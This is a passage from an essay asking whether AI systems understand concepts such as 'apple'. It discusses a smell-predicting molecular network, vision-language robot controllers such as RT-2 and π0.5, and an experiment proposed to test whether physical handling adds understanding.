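The network receives a molecule as a list of atoms and the bonds between them. It represents each atom with numbers, updates them several times based on the atoms bonded to it, and combines the results into one vector for the molecule. It then uses that vector to predict which words people would use to describe the molecule's smell. It learned from about 5,000 molecules that perfumers and flavour chemists had described with words such as "fruity", "green" and "apple". Molecules that people describe in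 similar ways end up with vectors that are close together, even if their structures look quite different.

To test the network fairly, the researchers chose 400 molecules that were new to it and had a trained panel of at least 15 people rate each one on 55 words. For 53% of the molecules, the network's description was closer to the panel's average than the median panellist's was. The network therefore described unfamiliar molecules about as reliably as one trained person, though this is not very hard to do, because people disagree a good deal about smells.

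A real apple gives off hundreds of compounds, in proportions that depend on its variety and ripeness, and the smell of a mixture is not the sum of the smells of its parts. Gary Tom and colleagues (2025), in *From Molecules to Mixtures*, extended the approach to predict how similar two mixtures smell to people. Mixtures are closer to what a real fruit gives off, though scientists prepare most of the mixtures used in such research in the laboratory.

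The network captures much of the similarity structure of human smell. It could predict that an ester smells of apple and that another molecule smells more of pear. But it doesn't detect molecules itself, so a chemist has to supply their structures. It also learned what counts as "apple" from people who had smelled things, so its success depends partly on their sense of smell. If it were connected to an instrument that identifies compounds in the air, it could probably tell a bowl of apples from a bowl of onions, and it would then pass a simple version of Harnad's test.

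The network would still know very little about apples. Its label "apple" stands for a smell that a shampoo can have as well as a fruit. The label has no connection with trees, seeds or pies, and the network does not want to eat anything. Like Mary in her black-and-white room, a person with no sense of smell could study all the network's predictions without learning what apples smell like.

The network has learned about chemistry and a language model about apple trees and pies, so each could fill gaps in the other. Someone could combine them and test whether the result understood apples better, for example by having it predict how the smell of a stored apple would change over a month. Lee, Tom and their colleagues did not test this because they were studying smell, not concepts.

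### What a robot learns by handling things

Unlike these systems, a robot can act and observe what follows. It can press an apple and measure how far the flesh gives, or let it go and see that it rolls. Gibson, Dreyfus and Barsalou would all expect this to matter. Language models are also bad at rating how much movement contributes to the meaning of words, which is another reason to expect it to matter.

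Much current robot learning starts from a vision-language model. Developers collect recordings of a person or robot carrying out an instruction such as "put the apple in the bowl", and train the model to predict the next movement from the instruction and the camera image. Google DeepMind's RT-2, from 2023, represented each movement as a short string of tokens, so the model could generate movements the same way it generated text. This closely resembles Searle's example of a man inside a robot who manipulates symbols without knowing that some come from a camera and others move the robot's limbs.

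RT-2 could also use knowledge that was not in its robot recordings. When its developers asked for something to hammer a nail with, it picked out a rock, almost the same example Gibson had used to explain affordances. The knowledge that rocks can serve as hammers came from text and pictures on the web, and the robot training let the model act on it. This shows that words and pictures can improve a robot's handling of things, but leaves open whether handling things improves a model's understanding of them.

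However, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found in *ChatVLA* that training a vision-language model to control a robot could overwrite its existing links between pictures and words. They recovered much of the lost ability by mixing pictures and text back into the later stages of training and by giving control and understanding partly separate portions of the network. Much of the loss can therefore be avoided, but preserving what a model knew about apples would not show that robot training had added to that knowledge.

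A robot can also succeed at a task without using the instruction. In one scene that Xie and Alanwar used, only the instruction identified the task, and their robot controller completed the right task in 97% of trials. In other scenes, each layout of objects had appeared with only one task during training. When the researchers changed the instruction in those scenes, the same kind of controller never followed the new one. If a bowl had always stood beside the apple whenever the task was to move the apple, such a robot would presumably go on moving the apple even when told to move the pear.

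A second type of controller, π0.5, followed the changed instruction in 28% of the same trials and completed neither task in 42%. The researchers also added a visual tag identifying the task to every training picture, but the controller they trained on these pictures never learned to use the tag because the written instructions already identified the task. In each case, the robot learned whatever was enough to succeed in training. A robot that moves apples perfectly may therefore have learned where to move its arm in a particular kitchen but little about apples.

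In people, too, skill and understanding don't always go together. Some people born without hands understand hand actions about as well as others do, and an expert juggler need not know more about apples than a botanist who can't juggle. To show that handling objects has changed a model's concepts of them, researchers would have to find a change in something other than how well it handles them.

Researchers could test whether a robot's body adds anything by using the control that worked well with the head-camera model. They could train two copies of a vision-language model on the same recordings of a robot gripping, squeezing, cutting and dropping fruit. One copy would get the true record of the robot's movements and touch readings, and the other would get the same records paired with the wrong clips. Both would then answer new questions in words, without a robot or a picture, such as whether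 an apple would stay put on a tilted plate, how a mealy apple feels different from a crisp one under the thumb, and which of two bruised apples was dropped from higher up. Both copies could also repeat the ratings of movement on which language models do poorly.

None of the robot studies described here made that comparison. RT-2, *ChatVLA*, and Xie and Alanwar's experiments show what robots can do and which clues they rely on, but not whether a model that has handled thousands of apples understands the word "apple" any differently from one that has only read about them.
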